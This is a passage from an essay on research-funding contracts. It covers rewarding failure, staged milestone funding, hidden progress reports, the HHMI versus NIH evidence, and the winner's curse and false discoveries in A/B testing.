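| Failure, success | 1.4 | 46.7 | 1.1 | 40 |
| Success, failure | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Success, success | 0.84 | 133.3 | 1.44 | 59.6 |

The order of results matters as well as their number. In the radical example, a laboratory that fails and then succeeds gets 46.7, while one that succeeds and then fails gets nothing. Even two failures pay more than a success followed by a failure. The payment for failure, w_F, grows quickly with the cost of the new method. If the method cost the laboratory 15 instead of 10, w_F would be 61.

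### Why the laboratory doesn't just idle

An obvious objection is that anyone can fail. An idle laboratory fails in the first stage 75 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for one that explores, so a payment for failure alone would reward idling. The large delayed payment is what prevents this. Under the contract for the radical example, the laboratory's options look like this:

| Plan | Chance of early failure | Chance of two successes | Expected pay | Expected cost | Net |
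|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 70% | 21% | 46.7 | 20 | 26.7 |
| Exploit | 50% | 25% | 46.7 | 20 | 26.7 |
| Idle, then use the known method | 75% | 12.5% | 36.7 | 10 | 26.7 |
| Idle in both stages | 75% | 6.25% | 20.8 | 0 | 20.8 |

The first three plans tie because the foundation has cut the payments to the minimum. The model assumes that the laboratory breaks ties in the foundation's favour, but a real funder would pay more than the minimum. The payment for failure makes exploring more attractive than exploiting, and the payment for two successes makes exploring more attractive than idling.

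A laboratory might also hide an early success to collect the payment for failure. Manso points out that it would then lose its chance at the big reward. Here, a laboratory whose new method has just worked can expect to net 83 from the second stage if it reports the success. If it reports a failure, it can expect about 25, including the payment for failure.

### Commitment, termination and feedback

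All of this depends on the foundation making a promise in the first stage that it has to keep in the second. If it can only sign a contract for one stage at a time, the laboratory prefers the known method when the first contract rewards success and prefers to idle when it rewards failure. Changing the size of the rewards doesn't help, because the laboratory could match the new method's 30 percent success rate at a fifth of the cost by using the known method one time in five and idling otherwise.

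The prospect of a second contract doesn't help much either. Once the first stage is over, an uncommitted foundation will offer only enough to prevent idling. After a successful trial of the new method, that is 22, compared with 133 in the long contract. In the radical example, short contracts can therefore produce exploration only if the new method costs the laboratory less than about 28 percent of what the known one costs. In the moderate example, they can barely produce it when costs are equal, and the expected payment is 42.5, compared with 32.4 under a long contract. A foundation that wants the known method loses nothing by signing one stage at a time.

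Threatening to end the project after a failure has mixed effects. In both examples, a laboratory that fails early can still expect to net 10 from the second stage, so termination costs it 10. In the radical example, the threat makes idling less attractive relative to exploring by 0.5, since idle laboratories fail slightly more often, but it makes exploiting more attractive by 2. Manso finds that if the main temptation is the known method, the funder can benefit from committing to continue a project it would rather stop. If the main temptation is idling, the funder may do better by stopping too readily.

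The laboratory also needs to know whether its first attempt worked so that it can drop a bad method. A foundation that runs the test itself should share the result promptly. For exploitation, where the laboratory does the same thing whatever happens, the foundation should withhold the interim result, according to the model.

Staff may not believe a promise to tolerate failure. Bank of America set up a team to test new ideas in 25 branches and gave it a target failure rate of 30 percent, but only 10 percent of the tests failed in the first year. The team's leader, whom Manso quotes, explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

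### When a funder can reward something better than failure

Payment for failure makes sense in this model partly because a stage has only two possible outcomes. Manso acknowledges that if the new method could produce a big success in the first stage, the best contract might reward that instead. This is probably the most useful qualification for a milestone contract. An early result that the known method almost never produces would have a high likelihood ratio against both exploiting and idling, so the foundation could pay for success. But such results are rare, and a risk-averse laboratory won't give much weight to a reward for them, so Manso expects rewards for failure to be more common in practice.

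The foundation can often see, at least roughly, which method the laboratory used, but the model also assumes that it can't. *Optimal Incentives for Corporate Innovation* (Celentani, Loveira and Ruiz-Verdú, 2023) studies a manager who can investigate a new technology and then decide whether to adopt it. The owner can see the decision, but not the investigation or what the manager learned. The best contract pays a flat amount if the manager stays with the old technology. If the manager adopts the new one, the contract pays a large bonus for success and nothing for failure.

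For example, suppose the old technology succeeds 60 percent of the time. The new one is equally likely to be good, with an 80 percent chance of success, or bad, with a 20 percent chance. Investigating which it is costs the manager 10 and gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. The owner should then pay 111 for a successful innovation, 0 for a failed one and a flat 56 for keeping the old technology. These payments give the manager reason to investigate, and then to innovate only if the news is good.

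This is nearly the reverse of tolerating failure, but the two models address different problems. Manso's principal knows it wants exploration but can't tell whether it happened, while the owner in Celentani and colleagues can tell whether innovation happened but doesn't know whether it is a good idea. If a grant can require a verifiable trial of a new technique, the funder has less need to infer exploration from a failure. But if verification is so weak that the laboratory can run a token trial and go back to its old method, the funder again can't tell whether exploration happened, as in Manso's model.

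### Is innovation just harder to measure?

There is an older and simpler explanation for why funders of innovation should go easy on failure. Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, argues that innovative projects are riskier and more erratic than routine ones, so their results are noisier evidence of what the agent did. In his model, output equals effort plus a random error with variance σ². The agent has risk aversion ρ, and effort e costs it ke²/2. The best share of output to give the agent is

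α = 1/(1 + ρkσ²).

If ρk = 1, the agent should get half the output when the variance is 1 and a fifth when it is 4. So the noisier the project, the less pay should depend on results and the less a failure should cost the agent. Holmström adds that the principal should then monitor the work more closely to make up for the weaker incentive, so a funder who tolerates failure should also increase monitoring.

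The two theories recommend different contracts. In Holmström's, a risk-neutral agent should bear the full consequences of failure however noisy the project is, since α = 1 when ρ = 0, whereas in Manso's, even a risk-neutral agent needs both protection from early failure and strong rewards for later success. Noise alone also would not explain why an agent who fails and then succeeds should earn more than one who succeeds and then fails. Both theories could be right about the same project, since a risky new method may also be hard to evaluate.

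### The lemonade stand

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested some of these predictions in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, the price, and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district and mentioned that the manager had never tried another location. The best location was by the school, but it required a very different lemonade that was cheap, sweet and pink. Participants could fine-tune the old strategy or move the stand and start almost from scratch.

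The experimenters randomly assigned people to different pay schemes. Some got a fixed wage of 50 francs (50 cents) per period, some got half of all their profits, and some got half of their profits from the last ten periods only. Two more groups were also promised half of their profits from the last ten periods, but their game would end after the first ten periods if they had earned less than 800 francs, a threshold they could reach without exploring. One of these two groups would get 250 francs if their game ended early.

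| Pay scheme | Participants | Choices away from the business district, first 10 periods | At the school in the final period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of later profits | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Half of later profits, with termination | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with compensation | 78 | 59% | 65% |

Paying only for later profits also produced the highest average profit per period, 111 francs, compared with 102 for the fixed wage and 96 for the ordinary profit share. People paid this way spent more time on their decisions in the first half than people on a fixed wage did, even though their profits in that half earned them nothing. They also kept better records of what they had tried. The fixed-wage group explored a fair amount but less systematically.

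The fixed wage and the delayed profit share both protect people from early failure, so the difference in their results suggests that tolerating failure isn't enough without a later reward. Under the ordinary profit share, more risk-averse participants explored less, in line with Holmström's emphasis on risk. But even the less risk-averse participants were less likely to end up at the school under that scheme than under the delayed one. The experiment didn't vary how noisy profits were, so it can't show how much noise matters.

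The evidence on compensation after termination is weaker than it looks in the table, because the last column leaves out people whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso compared everyone's location after ten periods, the compensation made no statistically significant difference, but the threat of termination was still harmful.

People may also have read the delayed profit share as a hint that they ought to explore. To test this, the experimenters showed 70 more people both contracts and had them roll a die to determine which they got. The school was the final choice of 69 percent of those with the delayed share and 39 percent of those with the ordinary one, so hints probably don't explain the result.

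A second experiment followed the theoretical model more closely. In each of two periods, thirty participants could stay at home for free, prospect on a mountain that yielded gold half the time, or try a new mountain that either always had gold or never did. When they knew the new mountain had a 35 percent chance of having gold, 24 tried it first if they earned a share of the gold from the second period only. Nine did if they earned the same share in both periods, and three did on a fixed wage. To get risk-neutral people to explore with a share of the gold from both periods, the principal would have had to offer them 27 percent instead of 10.

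When the chance of a rich mountain was only 5 percent, over half the participants under the delayed contract stayed at home in the first period, and the principal's expected profit was 59, compared with 76 under the ordinary share. Delaying the reward is a bad idea if the new method isn't promising enough to make people try it.

Under the delayed contract without the threat of termination, early results did not affect pay. Only the version with compensation paid people after an early failure, to soften the threat of termination. Participants under that version still explored less than those who had the delayed contract and no threat. So the experiments support tolerating failure but provide little evidence on the more surprising recommendation to reward it. Huang (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered a repeat of the lemonade experiment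 with at least 379 participants in China and 144 in the United States. In March 2026, the registry still listed it as under way, with no results.

Some evidence from companies suggests that ordinary performance pay pushes researchers toward safer work. In *Does pay-for-performance distort researchers’ innovation behavior?*, Wu and Luo (2025) used a policy change affecting listed Chinese firms and found that performance pay led to fewer inventions and more utility models, a lesser category of innovation. Researchers also earned more by producing more of the lower-quality output.

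### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grants

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway. It worked, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting research. But he wrote that the NIH would have cut off his funding if he hadn't had good data in time.

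Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce a comparison of two ways of funding biologists. The standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project, and is hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, appoints scientists for about five years at a time, lets them change direction and gives them detailed feedback. If it doesn't renew their appointment, it funds them for two more years while they look for other money.

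HHMI's practice resembles the contract in Manso's model quite closely. It dropped about 16 percent of investigators at their first review and 28 percent of the remainder at their second. An investigator's achievements in the preceding term helped predict the outcome of the second review but not the first.

The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI chooses people who already look exceptional, so comparing them with ordinary grantees would prove little. The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly depended on the NIH. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI investigators in their earlier high-impact papers, funding and other characteristics. They dropped 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

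By their preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment led a scientist to publish 39 percent more papers overall, 55 percent more in the top 5 percent by citations, and 97 percent more in the top 1 percent. HHMI investigators also moved further from their earlier topics and used newer keywords. The two groups' output stayed close for about three years and diverged only after four or five. A funder who judged the programme by a year-three milestone might have concluded that it had no effect.

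The HHMI investigators also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues see this as a sign of riskier work, and as hard to explain if HHMI just picks rising stars. But a scientist who publishes more will have more flops even at the same level of risk. Since total output rose by 39 percent, the share of papers that flopped may not have risen, although the two estimates come from different methods and aren't strictly comparable. The near-doubling of top papers and the change in topics are better evidence of exploration.

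Matching can only account for what the researchers could measure. HHMI's panel may be good at spotting people who are about to branch out, and those people might have done so with NIH money too. Universities nominate candidates for HHMI, so scientists can't apply just because they like risk, but the panel could still select people who do.

Even if the appointment caused the difference, its incentives may not be the reason. HHMI investigators have larger research budgets, and they don't publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. They also gain prestige, which could attract citations whatever the quality of the work. According to Grant in the magazine *The Scientist*, Azoulay and others later isolated this effect by looking at papers published just before an appointment, which got 12 percent more citations than expected. That is far too small to explain a 97 percent increase in top papers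 by itself. But money, prestige, freedom and better trainees all come with the appointment, and the original study can't fully separate their effects from that of the lenient first review.

The science blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the model would work beyond a narrow elite. Azoulay and colleagues share the doubt about wider use, since only exceptionally promising scientists are eligible for HHMI and nobody knows how easily the programme could grow or how much that would cost. A funder less sure of its grantees would need to worry more about idleness, so it would depend more on the later reward.

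## Staged projects: when to pay, and whether to pay for reported progress

Some research projects cannot succeed, and nobody knows which ones until someone has tried. A laboratory that works for a year without success learns that the project is less promising than it looked, while one that spends the year on something else learns nothing and stays hopeful. The foundation sees no success in either case, so it can't tell how hopeful the laboratory should be. This gives the laboratory a reason to delay, which affects when the foundation should pay and how long it should keep funding.

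### How work without success changes beliefs

Li (2026) gives a three-period example in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*. The amounts below are ten times Li's, so that a period of work again costs 10. The project is good with probability 0.75 and otherwise bad. In each period of work, the laboratory succeeds with probability 0.5 if the project is good and 0.1 if it is bad. Success is worth 80 to the foundation and ends the project. If the project is good, each period of work also has a 0.1 chance of producing a *finding*, such as a promising microscope reading, which proves that the project is good but has no value in itself. A laboratory that idles gets neither a success nor a finding.

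A period of work produces neither one with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if the project is good and 0.9 if it is bad. Each period that produces neither therefore halves the odds that the project is good.

| Period | Odds that the project is good | Probability that it is good | Chance of success this period | Bonus that just covers the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 40% | 25 |
| 2 | 3 to 2 | 60% | 34% | 29.4 |
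| 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% | 27% | 36.8 |

Assume for now that the foundation can see any finding. After a finding, a bonus of 10/0.5 = 20 covers the cost of each period's work, and the laboratory can continue until it succeeds.

Until then, the foundation might offer the bonuses in the last column. A laboratory that always works would break even. The third bonus is set for a laboratory that has grown pessimistic after working and failing twice. But one that idles for two periods and works only in the third still thinks the project has a 75 percent chance of being good, so it expects to net 0.4 × 36.8 − 10 = 4.7.

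To remove the temptation to wait, the foundation has to pay 36.8 for success in any of the three periods, which gives the laboratory a rent of 6.2. This rent comes entirely from the option to delay, so its source differs from that of the rents in the earlier sections. An idle laboratory never succeeds here, so with a single period there would be no rent.

Funding the project for longer makes the last bonus higher, and the earlier bonuses have to rise with it. The rent therefore grows quickly:

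| Periods funded without a finding | Bonus | Value of the project after the cost of work | Laboratory's rent | Left for the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 24.3 | 0 | 24.3 |
| 2 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 1.8 | 33.2 |
| 3 | 36.8 | 39.5 | 6.2 | 33.4 |
| 4 | 47.8 | 41.4 | 13.7 | 27.7 |

The foundation does best by stopping after three periods. If it could watch the work and pay for it directly, the project would be worth trying for six periods.

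### Why funding stops too early

Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, study a start-up whose founder controls the investor's money and can spend it on herself. If she does, she benefits from the money and can also ask for another round, because the untested idea still looks good enough to justify one. Funding stops too early whether or not the investor can see where the money goes.

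An investor who can see whether the founder diverts money may do worse than one who can't. Suppose he sees that she has diverted this year's money but can't prove it in court. Because the money wasn't spent on the project, he knows the project is exactly as promising as it was a year ago, so he has good reason to fund it again. The founder can predict this, so she has little to lose by diverting. The investor's only defence is to release money more and more slowly, until he is releasing very little. An investor who can't see diversion treats every year without success as bad news about the project and therefore stops funding at a definite time, but he has to pay the kind of rent in the example above.

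The 2001 draft concludes that both sides are better off when the investor can't see. The abstract of the 2005 published version instead describes a trade-off between the investor's lack of commitment when he can see and the rent when he can't. I would be wary of using either version to argue for less monitoring. The well-informed investor's problem is that he can't commit to stopping, and a foundation may be able to fix that directly by announcing a final date and keeping to it.

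### When the laboratory also knows its own ability

Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, add a laboratory that knows how able it is when the funder doesn't. In their model only good projects succeed. If a laboratory of ability λ succeeds with probability λ in each period of work on a good project, and β₀ is the initial probability that the project is good, then after t − 1 failures the probability is

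β_t = β₀(1 − λ)^(t−1) / [β₀(1 − λ)^(t−1) + 1 − β₀].

Greater ability can justify a longer or a shorter trial. If the project is good, a more able laboratory is more likely to succeed in any period, but its failures are stronger evidence that the project is bad. Suppose success is worth 100, work costs 10 a period and the project is good with probability 0.75. The laboratory should then try for at most two periods if λ = 0.14, five if λ = 0.2, and two if λ = 0.8.

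Halac and colleagues first let the funder charge the laboratory an upfront fee. Hidden effort or hidden ability alone then does no harm, but the combination does, because an able laboratory can pretend to be a weak one and profit from succeeding more often than the funder expects. To make this less attractive, the funder offers two contracts. The one for able laboratories gives them the efficient amount of time, while the one for weak laboratories usually ends sooner than is efficient. If the funder can't take money from the laboratory, both kinds earn a rent and both may have to stop too early.

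A better pool of applicants can therefore lead to fewer discoveries. If more laboratories are able, the funder loses more to the ones that pretend to be weak, so it cuts the weak laboratories' contracts further, which can lower the overall success rate. This means a funder can't judge the quality of its applicants just from how often they succeed.

### A public milestone that doesn't settle the question

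The projects discussed so far needed only one success to finish. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* (Wolf 2018) considers a project with two stages, where everyone sees when the laboratory completes the first, typically by building a prototype. A bad project can pass the first stage but not the second, so passing the first is evidence, but not proof, that the project is good. Passing early is stronger evidence than passing late.

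Suppose success in the three-period example completes only the first stage. Without a finding, a success raises the probability that the project is good to 94 percent in period 1, 88 percent in period 2 and 79 percent in period 3.

These differences give the laboratory a reason to reach the milestone late. The more doubtful the project looks at the start of the second stage, the larger the final bonus the funder must offer to keep the laboratory working. If the second stage lasts up to time T, work costs c per unit of time and a good project succeeds at rate λ, then Wolf's formula for the laboratory's rent from that stage is

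c(1 − p)[(e^(λT) − 1)/λ − T],

where p is the probability that the project is good when the stage begins. With c = 10, λ = 1 and T = 1, the rent is 0.45 after a success in period 1, 0.84 after one in period 2 and 1.5 after one in period 3. A laboratory that idled in period 1 and succeeded in period 2 would do better than the 0.84. The foundation would set the bonus for a project with an 88 percent chance, while the laboratory would know that the chance was 94 percent and expect 1.5.

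The funder therefore has to make the total reward for an early milestone larger than the reward for a late one. It can pay cash or extend the second-stage deadline, which gives the laboratory more chances to win the final bonus. A longer deadline creates value because the second stage would otherwise end too soon. But it also makes hidden optimism more profitable, while a cash payment is worth the same whatever the laboratory believes.

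The best contract rewards a very early success only with a longer deadline. For later successes, the deadline is shorter and more of the reward is in cash. If the funder can hire someone else for the second stage, a laboratory that succeeds late enough gets its cash and loses the project, even though everyone knows it could do the remaining work. The funder replaces it because a laboratory with no second stage to look forward to has less to gain from delay.

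Splitting the project into stages isn't always worthwhile in this model. The funder learns something at the milestone, but the laboratory is tempted to distort that information, and the funder has to pay more as a result. In Wolf's numerical examples, staging tends to be worthwhile when the initial chance of success is low.

The empirical support is suggestive at best. Wolf cites Lerner and Wulf, who found that heads of research whose patents do well earn more and receive a larger share of their pay as long-term rewards. This finding fits the theory, but many other theories of pay would predict it too.

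### Progress that only the laboratory can see

A foundation often can't tell whether a laboratory has finished an intermediate stage, so it has to ask. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, analyse a project that needs two breakthroughs. Only the agent sees the first, and can't prove it happened, while everyone sees the second. Everyone knows the project is feasible, so the agent's beliefs about its feasibility don't change. The agent can divert the funding for its own benefit, as in Bergemann and Hege.

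Suppose the foundation sets one deadline for the whole project. A laboratory that still hasn't made the first breakthrough as the deadline approaches has little chance of making both, so it gives up and diverts the money. The foundation would like to stop funding such a laboratory. But if it threatens to stop unless the laboratory reports progress, the laboratory will report progress whether or not it has made any.

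Green and Taylor's solution has three parts:

- The foundation guarantees funding up to a *soft deadline*. It doesn't need any reports before then, and if the laboratory finishes the project in this time, its pay depends only on the date.
- At the soft deadline, the foundation asks whether the laboratory has made the first breakthrough. If the answer is yes, the laboratory gets a fairly short hard deadline to finish.
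- If the answer is no, the laboratory goes on probation. The foundation may end the project at any moment, with a constant risk, until the laboratory reports progress. It then gets the same hard deadline as if it had said yes at the start.

The short hard deadline discourages lying. Suppose each breakthrough takes a year on average. With six months left, a laboratory that has made the first breakthrough has a 39 percent chance of finishing, compared with 9 percent for one that still needs both. With two years left, the chances are 86 and 59 percent, so a laboratory that lied about the first breakthrough would be much more likely to finish, and would have more money to divert in the meantime.

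A laboratory on probation could lose the project at any time, which discourages it from keeping a breakthrough to itself. The foundation avoids a fixed cut-off date because a laboratory without a breakthrough would be tempted to claim one just before it. Preventing that would require giving laboratories even less time after they report, which would also hurt the honest ones. The foundation can draw a random termination date at the outset and keep it secret, instead of repeatedly tossing coins.

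In the model, the principal can also benefit from making reports slightly burdensome to submit, so some paperwork may be useful even if a phone call would convey the same information. Making the first stage moderately harder than the second helps too, but keeping the laboratory uninformed about its own progress does not.

### Findings that are only information

In Green and Taylor's model, the hidden breakthrough is a necessary part of the finished project. Often, though, the laboratory has only a reason for optimism. Li models this case and reaches a quite different conclusion, that the funder can do as well as possible without paying for reports.

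The three-period example shows why. Suppose that only the laboratory can see a finding. The earlier contract paid a bonus of 36.8 for success before a finding and 20 for success after one. A laboratory that makes a finding in period 1 and reports it can then expect only to cover its costs. If it keeps quiet and works through periods 2 and 3 for the higher bonus, it expects to net 12.6. The foundation could get an honest report by promising the laboratory as much as it would earn by keeping quiet, but it would then lose the saving from paying less after good news, which was its reason for asking for reports.

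Instead, the foundation can announce in advance a single schedule that applies whatever the laboratory reports. In the example, the best schedule pays 35.7 for success in period 1, 36.1 in period 2, 36.8 in period 3 and 20 at any later date. A laboratory without a finding stops after period 3, because 20 is too little for such a doubtful project. A laboratory with a finding is willing to continue until it succeeds. The finding still determines how long the work continues, but the laboratory doesn't have to report it.

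The first two bonuses can be slightly below 36.8 because the prospect of a finding also motivates the laboratory. After a finding in period 1, it can expect to net 12.3 from the remaining two high bonuses. A finding in period 2 is worth 8.4 and one in period 3 is worth nothing extra, so the bonus has to rise as this incentive fades.

Li's result depends on the laboratory's ability to conceal findings, not on its ability to fake them. A laboratory that invents a finding in the earlier contract gets the right to a bonus of 20. Its chance of success is at most 40 percent, so that right is worth no more than 8 a period, which is less than the 10 the work costs. Li also considers findings that come with evidence nobody can forge. The laboratory then cannot fake a finding, but it can still withhold the evidence, and the same contract remains optimal. In this model, the foundation therefore gains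 nothing by requiring proof of interim findings. Proof would matter if the foundation paid cash for each reported finding, because faking would then be profitable.

In the three-period example, the laboratory's privacy costs the foundation almost nothing, raising the rent from 6.16 to 6.18. The cost is small here partly because findings are rare. In another of Li's examples, privacy makes the foundation cut the research stage from six periods to five, and both sides end up worse off.

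The funder needs reports in Green and Taylor's model but not in Li's. One important difference is what the agent gains by doing nothing. Green and Taylor's agent enjoys spending the funder's money, so the funder needs to know when to stop funding, and the threat of termination is a real punishment. Li's agent is paid only for success and gains nothing by idling, so the funder can safely leave an offer open. A laboratory living on a large annual grant is closer to Green and Taylor's case, while a firm that bears its own costs and competes for a prize is closer to Li's.

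### If a finding isn't conclusive

A promising microscope reading rarely proves that a drug will work. If bad projects also sometimes produce findings, the laboratory keeps learning after it has one, and each further period without success makes it more pessimistic. Idling preserves its optimism after a finding, just as it does before one. The foundation has to pay the laboratory a rent to keep it working, and this rent grows with the length of the extra work. The foundation can therefore no longer let a laboratory with a finding continue until it succeeds, and has to choose how long to let it continue after each report.

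The laboratory also has more ways to exploit the contract. It might idle to stay optimistic, then work, and hold back a finding until reporting it pays most. Li doesn't have a general solution for this case. A single announced schedule is still optimal in one numerical example, and Li proves that the loss from ignoring reports shrinks to zero as findings become conclusive. So there is a strong argument against paying for reports of nearly conclusive findings, but whether to pay for reports of weaker ones remains an open question.

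### Should early success pay more than late success?

These models seem to give conflicting results on whether rewards should rise or fall over time. The bonus rises in Li's research stage and in Halac and colleagues' contract for weak laboratories. In Wolf's model, the total reward for the first milestone falls, as does the reward in the one-stage version of Green and Taylor's model.

The difference comes from what the laboratory gains by delaying. If it can live on the funding, every month of delay is worth something to it, so early success has to pay more. The same is true if a late milestone leads to a more generous second stage. If the laboratory gains neither, a roughly constant bonus is enough to prevent delay when it doesn't mind waiting for money. When it prefers money sooner, waiting is costly, so the early bonuses can be lower. With P_t for the chance of success in period t and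 δ for the value today of one unit of money next period, Halac and colleagues' rule is

b_t = (1 − δ)c/P_t + δb_(t+1).

In the three-period example with public findings, δ = 0.9 gives bonuses of 35.0, 36.1 and 36.8.

If the bonus rises over time, a laboratory may withhold a success until the bonus goes up. Halac and colleagues' rule avoids this because the bonus never rises fast enough to make up for the wait. Li's schedule doesn't avoid it when the laboratory doesn't mind waiting. Li shows that, for a given length of research stage, the foundation should then use a schedule that never rises. In the three-period example, it would pay about 35.6 for success at any time, and the laboratory's rent would be 6.3 instead of 6.2. Varying the bonus by date gains so little, at least in this example, that I expect most funders to prefer a constant one.

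### Staged funding at the NIH and in biotech

The NIH requires annual progress reports and uses them to decide whether to continue a grant. It generally sets the amount for each future year in the original award, "subject to the availability of funds and satisfactory progress of the project". Li points out that this resembles the optimal contract, because information affects whether the work continues but not the rate of pay.

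The resemblance is only partial. The NIH mostly pays research costs in advance and doesn't offer a bonus for success, whereas Li's contract consists entirely of such bonuses. The NIH may also fix a budget for each year simply because that is easier to administer. In Li's model, the laboratory decides when to stop, so the funder wouldn't need the reports that the NIH collects.

That use of reports is closer to Green and Taylor's model. They quote the ALS Association, a charity that funds research on motor neurone disease, which pays grantees after the first year only if their annual reports are satisfactory. They know of no funder that announces a random termination date, but they note that funders are often vague about what happens when a report is late. The NIH, for example, warned grantees with an extremely late report that "you risk losing funding". Green and Taylor interpret this as a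 soft deadline, but it could equally be the ordinary caution of an agency that wants to keep its options open.

Staging is common. Li cites a 2007 study by Robinson and Stuart, who found it throughout biotech alliances, and the US government's small-business research programme by default funds a feasibility phase before development. Wolf cites a study in which 73 percent of sampled venture capital contracts involved staging. None of this shows which theory is right, because under almost any of them it makes sense to divide a risky project into parts.

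In a 1997 survey that Li cites, 19.8 percent of life-science faculty said they had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. In a survey of software practitioners that Green and Taylor cite, 86 percent had come across false reports. These figures don't show whether researchers are more likely to hide progress or to invent it, because the first counts people who delayed publication themselves and the second counts people who encountered false reports. Delaying publication also isn't the same as hiding results from a funder. But both problems seem common enough that a funder shouldn't design a contract around only one of them.

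### Milestones or royalties?

When a biotechnology company licenses a drug candidate to a large drug company, the contract typically combines an upfront fee, milestone payments and *royalties*, which are a percentage of sales. The drug company does the remaining work and makes the payments, so a milestone payment is part of what it pays for the candidate and gives it no extra reason to reach the milestone.

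Crama, De Reyck and Degraeve (2008), in *Milestone Payments or Royalties?*, examine what the seller should ask for when the two sides disagree about the drug's chance of passing its trials. The question came from Phytopharm, a British company preparing to negotiate such a licence. Suppose the seller puts the chance at 60 percent and the buyer at 40 percent. A milestone payment of 100 on approval is then worth 60 to the seller, but the buyer expects it to cost only 40. If the buyer paid that expected cost upfront instead, the seller would get just 40. So a seller who is more confident than the buyer should take at least some of the money at completion, even if it dislikes risk.

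Royalties also pay the seller only if the drug succeeds, but they give the buyer less reason to spend money on marketing. With a 10 percent royalty, the buyer keeps only 90 percent of the revenue from each additional sale. A milestone payment doesn't have this effect, because it is the same however well the drug sells.

A confident buyer may pretend to be doubtful to get a lower price from the seller. Payments that depend on success make this less attractive, since a buyer who expects the drug to succeed also expects to make them. Crama and colleagues find that a seller who can't observe the buyer's confidence should rely more on payments at completion, and that the royalty should be lower for more confident buyers. As in Halac and colleagues' model, hidden effort can do harm only when combined with hidden information. Only a risk-averse seller should ask for both an upfront fee and a milestone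 payment.

Many real licences include both, which may mean that biotechnology companies are risk-averse, or just that they need cash now. The model also assumes that the buyer's hidden effort affects sales but not the chance of passing the trials. If the biotechnology company still has research to do, a milestone payment gives it a reason to finish, and Crama and colleagues don't include this benefit in their comparison.

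## Milestones passed by luck: noisy tests and repeated attempts

The chance that an idle laboratory reaches the milestone, which we have so far treated as fixed, depends on how noisy the test is and how many times the laboratory can take it. A laboratory whose ideas are all worthless can still pass a well-designed test by luck if it tests enough of them.

### Why winners disappoint

Anyone who picks the highest test scores also picks good luck, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Suppose the true values of a laboratory's ideas follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v, and the test adds independent noise with variance n. An idea that scores x then has an expected true value of

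x · v/(v + n).

On average, the idea is worth half its score if v and n are equal, and a fifth of its score if the noise has four times the variance of the true values. This bias, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*, comes from choosing the idea for its score. The score of an idea that the foundation chose before the test doesn't have it.

The exaggeration is worst when only significant results count and the test has low *power*, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with only 6 percent power. An estimate needed a lot of luck to reach significance, so the significant estimates exaggerated the true effect almost tenfold, and 24 percent of them had the wrong sign. A funder who plans the next stage around such a result will make it too small. In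 the guide's example, an early trial suggests that a drug cuts the rate of bad outcomes by 35 percent, so the researcher recruits 500 patients for the confirmatory trial. The true reduction is 8 percent, and the trial fails because it has too few patients to detect it.

The same thing happens in A/B tests, in which a firm shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse*, repeated eight tests of popular design changes, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. All eight effects were much smaller than previously claimed. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was in the opposite direction. Some of the changes may work better on other sites, but Vermeer and colleagues think it more likely that many of the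 original tests were too small.

A foundation that adds up the measured results of its successful grantees can make the same mistake across a whole programme. According to *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiment design, Lee and Shen showed in 2018 that adding up the effects of only the significant experiments can inflate the estimate of their total impact.

### How many passes are false positives?

Suppose a test passes a good idea with probability 0.8 and a worthless one with probability 0.025. The likelihood ratio is 32, so a pass is strong evidence that an idea is good. But if only 10 of every 100 ideas are good, on average 8 good ideas and 2.25 worthless ones will pass, so about 22 percent of passes will be false positives. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives the same figure for a typical organisation, where about 10 percent of ideas succeed.

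Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, analyzed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. They estimated that 18 to 25 percent of the results significant at the 5 percent level were false discoveries, meaning that the change had no effect. At the 10 percent level, the figure was 28 to 37 percent. The data are from 2014, according to MarketerHire's *A/B Testing Tips from Wharton*, so current rates may differ.

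Berman and Van den Bulte attribute these high false discovery rates mostly to the large share of changes that have no effect, about 70 percent, and not to low power. With that share, even a test that detected every real effect would have a false discovery rate of about 10 percent at the 5 percent significance level. The rate is higher when tests miss real effects.

### Forty worthless ideas

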